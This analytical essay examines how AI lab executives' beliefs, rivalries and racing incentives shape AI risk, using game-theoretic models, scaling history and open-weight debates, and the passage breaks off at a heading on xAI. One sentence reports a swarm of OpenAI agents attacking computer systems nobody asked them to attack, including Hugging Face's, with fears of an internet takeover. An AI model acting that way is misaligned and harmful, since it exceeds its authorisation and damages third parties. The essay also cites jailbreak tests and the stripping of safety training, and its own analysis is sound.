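Executives who give high estimates of AI risk usually defend their work by saying that others will take the gamble if they don't, rather than that the gamble is a good one. Amodei argues that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

He makes the same argument when he compares himself with Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction and at first urged other physicists to keep it secret. In VandeHei's account, Szilard decided that once the blueprint was known, America had to build or control the weapon or lose to Nazi Germany. He then drafted Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which led to the bomb project.

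To put this in the formula, let q be the chance that a rival builds the technology anyway, and r the risk of catastrophe if the rival is the one to do it. Then

- building is worth B(1 − p) − Lp
- abstaining is worth q[B(1 − r) − Lr]

Suppose B = 1 and L = 10, and a chief executive puts the risk at 20% if her own lab builds and 25% if the rival does. Building is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to her. If the rival builds instead, the outcome is worth 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75 to her. If she is 95% sure that the rival will go ahead, abstaining is worth −1.66, so she builds. If she thinks the chance is 50%, abstaining is worth −0.88, so she does not build. The two options are equally bad when q, the chance that the rival builds, is 1.2/1.75, or about 0.69.

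Two people can therefore agree completely about how dangerous AI is and still do opposite things because they disagree about what others will do. The example also shows how someone can build a technology and still sincerely warn about it, since at −1.2 she would rather nobody had it.

The break-even q depends heavily on how much riskier the rival is. If the rival's risk is 21% instead of 25%, she has to be 92% sure that the rival will build. If it is 40%, she needs to be only 35% sure. If the rival is exactly as safe as she is, she gains nothing by building, even if the rival is certain to build. The argument therefore depends on a low opinion of one's rivals, which several of these executives have. The more she cares about catastrophe, the surer she has to be that the rival will build. As L grows, the break-even q approaches p/r, which here is 80%.

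Szilard's own case should worry anyone who relies on the argument. His fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but the true q was far lower than he thought. Germany never came close to building one, and Allied investigators had good evidence of this by late 1944. The project continued anyway, and almost everyone except the physicist Joseph Rotblat stayed. Szilard petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan.

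### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the two labs as substitutes, so if one builds, the other's risk disappears. That would be right if the first powerful AI determined the outcome. If both labs build and each system is dangerous independently of the other, the combined risk is 1 − (0.8 × 0.75), or 40%. Joining in is then worth −3.4, much worse than staying out, even if the rival is certain to build.

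Amodei answers that Anthropic's presence makes the other companies safer by creating a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In the example, though, the executive's lab would have to cut the rival's risk from 25% to about 6% just to cancel the risk it adds. A careful competitor could conceivably have that much influence, but it would be remarkable, and nobody has shown that Anthropic has.

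The formula also treats q as fixed, but the decision to build changes it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that rivals will not necessarily race and that their decision can be influenced. The paper is mainly about states, but the history of the labs supports its argument. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they feared Google, and so gave Google a competitor. Amodei then left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Each founder could say that others were going to build AI anyway, but each new lab made this more likely to be true for everyone else.

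Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. They object that this argument leaves out most of the danger that racing creates, including the danger to the winner.

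A small amount of danger is enough to change the game. If it lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, an executive who expects the other side to hold back now does better by holding back too (3 against 2). One who expects the other side to race should still race (1 against 0). Both racing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each executive believes about the other.

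Amodei's plan of September 2026 would make sense if he thinks p has risen while q is still close to 1. He wanted to slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He fears that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months. Even so, he committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) points out that the plan's limits on the pace of development depend on coordination across the industry.

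If Altman would stop regardless of what his competitors did, he has rejected the argument that someone else will build it anyway. But he has also hinted at a joint effort, which he would hardly need if he were ready to stop alone.

### The most willing leader decides for everyone

When any one of several labs can take a risky step alone, the leader most willing to take it decides for all of them, so one leader's mistaken judgment can be enough to make it happen. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in a 2016 paper and named it the unilateralist's curse.

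Suppose that five labs could each release a model that is too dangerous to release. All five leaders are careful and want the same thing, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 41%. For n labs that each make the mistake with probability a, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − a)^n. At the same 10% error rate, that is 19% for two labs and 65% for ten.

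In this example, every leader's estimate contains some error, even though none of them is reckless. The leader who acts is the one whose error happened to be the most favourable. If the errors follow a bell curve, the most optimistic of five leaders will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too optimistic.

The 41% figure is correct only if the leaders make their mistakes independently, which they probably don't. People at the labs read the same research, and the labs hire one another's staff. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had also worked at OpenAI. Suppose the five leaders in effect share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance that at least one wrongly proceeds is then half of 10% plus half of 41%, or about 25%. If they always share one judgement, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single lab.

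When leaders' judgements are correlated, it is less likely that any of them will go wrong but more likely that all of them will. Suppose each of five leaders has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly proceeding. If their judgements were independent, all five would wrongly proceed once in 100,000 cases. If they fully shared one judgement, all five would do so once in ten, and no lab would be holding back to show that there was another way. Correlation also means that agreement among five labs that a model is safe may be little better as evidence than the opinion of one.

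Because of the curse, the executive effect can depend mostly on the least careful leader, which a forecaster who averages the leaders' attitudes would miss. Suppose four leaders each have a 2% chance of wrongly proceeding and the fifth has a 30% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one wrongly proceeds is 35%. Replacing the four careful leaders with ones who would never make this mistake lowers it only to 30%, while replacing the fifth with someone half as likely to make it lowers it to 22%.

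Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that actors in this position should give weight to the others' conclusions, for instance by going ahead only if most of them would. In the example with five equal leaders, a majority rule cuts the chance of a wrong release from 41% to under 1%. The leaders would have to accept being outvoted even when they are sure they are right, which people who start AI companies may be reluctant to do.

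The curse applies more when one lab's decision can't be reversed. It applies most when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because nobody can take them back. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off if it notices the problem in time.

### Races

Leaders in a race react to one another, unlike those in the unilateralist's curse, who each judge a danger without reacting to the others. A leader in a race may therefore cut testing even while knowing that more would be safer. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013.

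In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability, and the team with the highest result wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The model simplifies how much real companies mind losing to a single number, called enmity, e. At e = 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to do so itself. At e = 1, it regards a rival's safe success as no better than disaster.

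Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leading team is ahead by d and has safety level s. If the trailing team lets the leader win, its outcome is worth (1 − e)s. If it cuts its own safety just enough to overtake, its outcome is worth almost s − d. Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leading team can't raise its safety level above d/e without giving the trailing team a reason to overtake.

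With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50%. If it falls to 0.2, the leading team can be completely safe. The technology is the same in all three cases. They differ only in how much each team minds the other winning, which at a real lab is largely up to a few people at the top.

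Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, and that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, or even their own. A team that does not know it is slightly behind has less reason to take risks. The model's weakest assumption is that all safety work slows a team down. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so some safety work probably pays for itself.

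A newer model leaves even less room for caution. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two identical players, mainly with the United States and China in mind. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost I and, if the AI is safe, takes a prize V. The other player gets a share that Tan expects to be close to zero. If the AI is not safe, both lose L. When the second player gets nothing,

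- leading is worth (1 − p)V − pL − I
- following is worth −pL

The catastrophe term, pL, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player deploys as soon as V exceeds I/(1 − p), however large L is.

With p = 0.2, L = 10 and I = 1, a player with a rival will deploy for any prize above 1.25. A player with no rival would wait until the prize reached 3.75, when the expected gain would cover the expected catastrophe. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". At a prize of 3, for example, leading is worth −0.6 and following −2, so a rational player deploys despite expecting a loss. A planner who counted the harm to both players would wait for 6.25. If catastrophe becomes ten times as bad, the threshold without a rival rises to 26.25 but the threshold with one stays at 1.25, so the suicide region grows and the race does not slow.

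If Tan is right, an executive's opinion about how bad a catastrophe would be is irrelevant once the race is on. But this result depends on Tan's assumption that the follower suffers the catastrophe with the same probability as the leader, which is true only if the rival is certain to deploy, and to do so just as dangerously. Real executives don't have that certainty about their rivals. If the rival deploys with probability q, going first adds to the expected loss from catastrophe, and the threshold becomes [I + (1 − q)pL]/(1 − p). With the larger catastrophe (L = 100), a 10% chance that the rival holds back triples the threshold, from 1.25 to 3.75, and a 50% chance raises it to 13.75.

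Tan replies to a similar objection, based on a 2025 finding by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon that cooperation can be stable if the danger is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan accepts this for the start of a race, when players have yet to choose, but says that once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. That may be true of the last few weeks before a deployment, but it is less convincing for the years before, when a leader can still negotiate and waiting makes AI safer. Tan's model includes a formula in which longer research makes AI safer, but it does not work out the best time to deploy. Amodei's case for slowing down is that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

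Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of extinction, will not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. The attack by OpenAI's agents is a small test of this prediction. It helped persuade Amodei, the head of a competing lab, to call publicly for slower progress, which is unexpected under Tan's model. But he made the slowdown conditional on the others joining in, which fits the model.

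As remedies, Tan suggests making companies pay for liability in advance and guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example with L = 10, the loser would have to receive 40% of the prize for players to wait as long as the planner would.

Even in Tan's model, it matters whether a player believes its own AI would be safer than the rival's. Both players can believe this, though at least one of them must be wrong. For a player who does, going first has an added benefit of L(r − p), the expected loss avoided by keeping the rival from deploying. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". With risks of 20% and 25%, as in the earlier example, and L = 10, it lowers the threshold for deploying from 1.25 to 0.63. With L = 100 the threshold falls below zero, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The leaders who fear catastrophe most therefore race hardest, provided they trust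 themselves more than their rivals.

Tan treats the saviour premium as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the curse comes from honest errors about whether a step is safe. A leader moved by the saviour premium may know that the step is dangerous and take it to stop someone else from taking it first.

### Are founders selected for optimism?

People who think AI is too dangerous to build don't usually start companies to build it. Even if potential founders estimated the danger correctly on average, those who went on to found labs would tend to be the ones who had underestimated it.

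The build-or-abstain formula can illustrate the possible size of this effect. Suppose that B = 1, L = 10 and r = 0.25 as before, and that everyone thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will build. Someone should then build only if they estimate their own risk at below about 17%. If the true risk is 20% and people's estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 28% of them will decide to build, and their average estimate will be 14%. The people running labs will therefore believe the danger is about a third lower than it is, even though nobody has deceived themselves.

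The stated estimates don't look much like this. Amodei's 10–25% is, if anything, slightly higher than the 10–20% given by Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and helped found OpenAI that year. The more dismissive remarks have come from people such as Zuckerberg and Nadella, who were already running large technology companies when AI became important to them.

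If founders are selected for any trait, it is more likely to be self-confidence or a conviction that someone else will build AI regardless. Tan notes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have each justified going faster by claiming, in some form, that their company would handle AI more safely. Ordinary entrepreneurs think similarly. In a 1988 study by Arnold Cooper and colleagues, 81% of nearly 3,000 new business owners gave their own firm at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, and the owners were less hopeful about other businesses like theirs. A person who founds a restaurant on that belief mostly hurts themselves, but in Tan's model the same belief among AI founders produces the saviour premium.

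Running a lab may also change how an executive sees the risk. Altman went from describing AI as the "greatest threat" to saying, in November 2023, that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. The evidence may have reassured him, but someone who has spent years building a technology also has a motive to find it less alarming, and outsiders can't tell which explains the change.

Staff are selected in a similar way, since those who come to think the work indefensible can leave, as Coxon did. Those who remain are on average more willing to continue, so replacing the founder with a deputy promoted from among them may change very little, even if the founder's optimism strongly affects what the lab does. An outsider who had never wanted to build AI would be a much bigger change, but boards have little reason to hire one.

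## Beliefs about scaling, timelines and open release

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but in 2019 they were building very different things. Altman and Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, thought the way to AGI was to make language models much bigger. Hassabis thought it would take new scientific discoveries. At the time, these leaders' opinions of language models would have been a better guide than their ethics to what their labs would do next.

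### What scaling means

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss. Scaling means using a larger model, more text and more computing power to bring the loss down. In January 2020, ten researchers including Jared Kaplan and Amodei published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that the loss falls along a smooth curve. If C is the computing power and the lab spends it well, the loss is roughly proportional to

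C^(−0.05)

Using ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. These returns are very poor, but they are predictable, and few research projects can offer investors predictable returns.

The curve does not show what a model with 11% less loss will be able to do, so betting on scaling also meant believing that lower loss would keep producing useful abilities. That was a much more controversial claim in 2020.

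### The early bet at OpenAI

Amodei recalls first noticing the pattern in 2014, while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, and setting out the idea in an internal memo in 2017. An analysis he published with Danny Hernandez for OpenAI in May 2018 supports his account. They found that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months, and argued that it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of the day.

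OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July, and in 2020 released GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. An outside estimate put the computing bill for GPT-3's final training run at $4.6 million, less than 1% of the £477 million DeepMind lost in 2019. Even if salaries and failed runs made the true cost ten times higher, DeepMind could have afforded it. DeepMind also had access to the design GPT-3 used, the transformer, which Google's own researchers had invented and published in 2017. Belief is therefore a large part of the explanation for why DeepMind did not build such a model first.

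The bet has since become far more expensive. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, Altman discussed a buildout involving Nvidia, AMD, Samsung, Oracle and other partners. A month later he put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Unlike the 2020 bet, which a chief executive could make with a few convinced colleagues, the 2025 bet required suppliers and lenders who shared the belief or at least expected to be paid.

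Executives who believed in scaling could still differ on when to release a model. Anthropic had its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. Google had also kept its capable chatbot, LaMDA, from the public. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Anthropic and Google had released chatbots too. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of DeepMind, describes Google's hurried reply, the chatbot Bard, whose botched debut cut more than $100 billion from the company's market value.

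Testing periods later shrank at OpenAI too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Scaling contributed to this by showing every competitor what to build next. It also gave careful labs some warning of future advances. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable, only makes sense if one expects models to keep improving.

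### Hassabis's slower route

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 believing that AGI was achievable and should be built "safely and deliberately", in the words of Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). In *The AGI Chronicles*, the journalist Kevin Roose portrays him as deeply sceptical of scaling. In VandeHei's summary, Hassabis imagined that scientists and world leaders would govern the lab that developed AI, and that the public would see the AI only once the big problems had been solved.

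DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. This approach produced AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The lab also built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. According to a book review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", and DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019.

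DeepMind did not doubt scaling for as long as this suggests. In November and December 2020 it trained Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3. In 2022 its researchers corrected OpenAI's scaling work by showing that labs had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla outperformed Gopher at a quarter of the size, using about the same amount of computing. By then DeepMind understood scaling as well as anyone. It had not turned that knowledge into a product, and Google, which made its money from search advertising, also had commercial reasons for caution.

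After ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. He used a method he had learned in the video-game industry, suspending open-ended research at a chosen moment and moving everyone onto one shared project. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) credits this with putting Gemini ahead of OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years. It also reports that Hassabis has told Mallaby more than once that he no longer sees Gemini as taking time away from AGI research. But Nolan reported that by August 2026 the next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target.

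Hassabis seems to have only partly changed his mind. According to Lyall's *Demis Hassabis*, he accepts that scaling kept working for longer than many people expected. 정상록's *Demis Hassabis on AGI* reports that on the 20VC podcast he still thought scaling would get researchers only about halfway to AGI. It lists the ability to keep learning after training among the things he considers missing.

The world would not necessarily be safer if Hassabis had been right. A slower route would probably have left more time for testing, and fewer companies could have copied it. But an agent that learns everything by maximizing a reward might have been harder to align than a language model, which starts from human writing and can take instructions in plain English. His doubts slowed only DeepMind, and OpenAI went ahead anyway, so the fourth condition for an executive effect was not met.

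### How far to trust Roose's portraits

VandeHei describes his article as a distillation of Roose's book, interviews and podcast appearances, so it gives the conclusions without most of the evidence. Some of those conclusions can be checked. Papers, investments and models with known release dates confirm that OpenAI's leaders bet on scaling early. Mallaby's separate biography supports the claim that Hassabis doubted scaling, though both writers rely on people's memories of arguments that OpenAI later won.

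The claim that Altman has an "unshakable belief in limitless scaling" is partly interpretation. Altman wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal gain in intelligence takes several times the resources of the last. He thinks the gains are worth it because their economic value rises even faster. "Limitless" fairly describes his appetite for computing power, but he accepts that the returns in intelligence diminish.

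The description of Hassabis as "probably the most tortured of the three" is a judgement of character that no document could settle. VandeHei writes that selling DeepMind to Google "suffocated" him. In Mallaby's account, Sundar Pichai takes on the enormous spending, which frees Hassabis to concentrate on science. Both accounts could be true of different years, since DeepMind spent years seeking more independence from Google and failed to get it in 2021. Amodei's comparison of himself to Szilard is better evidence because he made it himself. VandeHei's interpretation, that Amodei must get there before "the reckless", is weaker evidence, and VandeHei admits he can't tell whether "the reckless" means China or Altman.

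### Timelines

In the autumn of 2024, Hassabis said that AGI might be as little as ten years away. By January 2025, he said it was probably three to five. That month, Altman said OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and Amodei expected powerful systems in two or three years. All three had just seen a new kind of model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Labs trained these models with reinforcement learning, so the method Hassabis had favoured turned out to matter, as did the scaling he had doubted.

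The three men were reacting to the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than three independent forecasts would. But their incentives differed. Altman made his declaration about two weeks before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Investors in such a plan want to hear that AGI is close. Hassabis could rely on Google's money, so his change of mind is probably better evidence. According to Nolan, he told staff in August 2026 that AGI was close, while giving up daily management and planning to spend more time on drug discovery.

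Expecting AGI soon can give an executive a reason to speed up or slow down, depending on how hard they think alignment is. An executive who expects AGI in two years and thinks alignment needs five has a reason to slow everyone down, while one who has the same timeline but thinks alignment is nearly solved has a reason to order more chips. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether an executive will race from their AGI date alone.

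A company's spending shows how confident it is in the date it forecasts. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had a hunch AI equal to a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away. He also said that Anthropic could not buy computing power as if this were certain, because being wrong about growth by a single year could bankrupt it. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue expects to grow tenfold and commits $100 billion to data centres. If it grows only fivefold, it has $50 billion in revenue to pay a $100 billion bill. A company that limits its spending because of this risk may still sincerely believe its forecast.

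### Zuckerberg and open weights

Anyone can run or modify a model whose weights are public. Meta announced its first Llama model in February 2023. CJR's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024) likened the announcement to throwing a grenade into the market. Meta meant the model for approved researchers, but somebody leaked the weights within about a week. That July, Meta made Llama 2 free for most businesses.

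Zuckerberg explained his reasons for releasing models openly in a July 2024 letter, when Meta released Llama 3.1. He argued that open models would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*). He also openly gave commercial reasons. Apple's control of the iPhone had constrained Meta for years, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI. Meta also did not rely on selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of chip time to train, or roughly $60 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knew the same arguments for openness but kept their best models closed, as one would expect of companies that sell access to them.

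Any company that is behind has a reason to release its models openly, whatever its head believes. Few customers will pay much for the third-best model, but a free one attracts developers, helps with recruitment and lowers the price leading companies can charge. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, notes that Meta has long championed open release and has also struggled to keep up with its rivals. In the manifesto, Zuckerberg also defended distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. He called it a matter of principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", but this principle also benefits companies with weaker models.

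Zuckerberg never promised to release every model openly, and he told Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop if a change in a model's abilities made release irresponsible. His approach visibly changed in the summer of 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed developers and Wang joined Meta. On July 30 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, without publishing its weights.

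Since then Meta has published some models and kept others private. In August 2026 it gave away Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. In early September it would not say whether it would release Muse Spark 1.3 openly (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). By late October it had published Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder private. Wang attributed the general policy to security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

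Fear of misuse may explain part of the change, but commercial reasons explain it at least as well. Meta's models now cost far more to build, and Meta loses more by giving them to rivals as they approach the frontier. European law also makes small open models more attractive. Kitson explains that the EU's AI Act spares open models some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. A published test that Muse Wonder failed and Muse Spark Open passed would be better evidence of a safety motive, but Meta has released no performance data for Muse Wonder.

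Meta has become more cautious, but it cannot recall the models it has already released. In 2023 Palisade Research, a safety group, removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for under $200. The next year Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, but by then the company could only object. Neither case led to a catastrophe, and Meta could reasonably reply that these models were too weak to cause one, though that defence weakens as each generation of models becomes more capable.

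### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek became widely known outside China, Liang told the Chinese publication 36Kr that a closed model gives only temporary protection against competitors, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was the knowledge its staff built up. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing, and said engineers were proud when others followed their work. He called openness more a matter of culture than of business, and said that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models.

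In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a step-by-step reasoning model, under a licence that lets anyone use it for almost anything. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The company kept publishing weights all year, even though R1 had made it famous and it could have tried to charge for its best work. This is decent evidence that Liang meant what he had told 36Kr about open release.

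Open release also suited DeepSeek's position. American export controls limited its supply of chips, so it gained users when other companies ran its models on their own machines. Foreign businesses that would never send their data to China could run R1 on their own servers. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, faced much the same conditions but argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. After R1, Baidu opened its own models. Liang's conviction probably affected how early DeepSeek opened its models and how consistently it has kept them open, but competition was enough to change the policy of an executive who had disagreed with him.

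Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o failed to block 86% of the prompts in the same test, so keeping weights private does not make a model safe. But it does let OpenAI fix GPT-4o after release, which DeepSeek cannot do for the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

R1 also put pressure on Altman, who said days later that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That summer he postponed the release of OpenAI's open model for more safety tests, saying that weights can't be pulled back once they're out. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

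## Personal rivalries and distrust between executives

OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI were all founded by people who did not trust someone else to build AGI. Beliefs about scaling help explain what these labs built, but not why their founders formed three competing companies instead of one. The number of labs matters for AI risk because each new lab adds a leader who may wrongly go ahead with a dangerous model.

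### OpenAI and the fear of Hassabis

In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's posts.

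Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk's fear of the company was partly about Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Nobody in the emails gives evidence for this description. A reader commenting on the archive points out that Hassabis is a champion at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards betraying one's allies, but this is weak evidence. According to Kevin Roose, Hassabis imagined scientists and world leaders governing a lab that won, which is nearly the opposite of one-man rule.

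OpenAI's founders also distrusted DeepMind's attempts at cooperation. In 2016, DeepMind and several large companies set up the Partnership on AI to develop good practices for the industry. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Musk in 2018 that Hassabis had created it to "steal OpenAI's thunder".

There was also a strategic reason to start OpenAI that did not depend on Hassabis's character. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Altman's first email mentions only Google. Musk's more personal fear probably affected how much he promised. He told the founders to announce $1 billion in funding and said he would cover whatever others did not. Fortune (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's count, he gave less than $45 million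 and other donors gave more than $90 million.

### The fight over control in 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI needed far more money than its donors were giving. In July, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that building AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever began planning a for-profit company.

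Musk, Brockman and Sutskever could not agree on who would control OpenAI. Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares and initial control. He said his control would soon be diluted as the board grew to perhaps 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, reported that Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

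On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk had said he did not want such control, but they expected him to change his mind as AGI got closer, because the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him.

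They did not trust Altman's motives either. They did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from raising these concerns sooner.

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. According to Zilis's notes, quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman said he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever.

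Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said publicly that this would avoid a conflict with Tesla's own AI work, and the emails give some support to a financial explanation. Three weeks earlier, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs. Karpathy thought OpenAI could compete only by using Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk agreed, but added that even then the chance of matching Google was small. In December 2018 he put the chance of OpenAI staying relevant at 0% unless it raised billions of dollars a year.

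OpenAI needed a new structure because it needed money, but the talks collapsed in September 2017 over control. By then, Musk and two of his three partners already wanted a for-profit. Musk later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which fitted both his judgement about money and his wish for power, since it would have put him in charge. OpenAI also lost its most famous donor because of the quarrel. In 2019 it set up its profit-making arm, with returns for the first investors capped at 100 times their money, and turned to Microsoft for funding. Given Karpathy's figures, it would probably have needed a partner of that size even if Musk had stayed.

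The emails are an incomplete record because lawyers and OpenAI's publicists chose most of them, and some passages are blacked out. The founders also settled many matters by phone or in person. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he preferred not to put either in an email.

### The split that produced Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela and Jared Kaplan. No comparable set of emails is public, so most of the evidence about their departure comes from what the founders said later, when they were already running a competitor.

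Amodei has given both a policy reason and a personal one for leaving OpenAI. He told *Fortune* in 2023 that his group believed in scaling but thought models also needed work on safety. He explained his departure in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz by saying that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy, and that anyone working for a leader with insincere motives is contributing to something bad. He did not name Altman. He has denied leaving because of Microsoft's investment. Money is not a good explanation either, because Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million, while OpenAI already had $1 billion from Microsoft.

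For Amodei, policy and character may be hard to separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that how dangerous AI turns out to be is largely up to its developers and to the societies that regulate them. On this view, a leader's character is a safety issue. If policy had been his main concern, a strong written guarantee might have kept him at OpenAI. The company already had one in its 2018 charter, which promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Amodei left anyway, which suggests that he doubted the people more than the policy.

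Anthropic is now the obvious candidate for that promise. Former OpenAI staff founded it, it states much the same goals, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks powerful AI could arrive next year. OpenAI still competes with it. The charter lets OpenAI judge which projects are value-aligned, so executives who distrust every rival never have to keep the promise. According to press reports, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about merging the companies in November 2023, during the few days when it had removed Altman. Amodei declined, so Altman can't have been the only obstacle to a merger.

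### The founding of xAI

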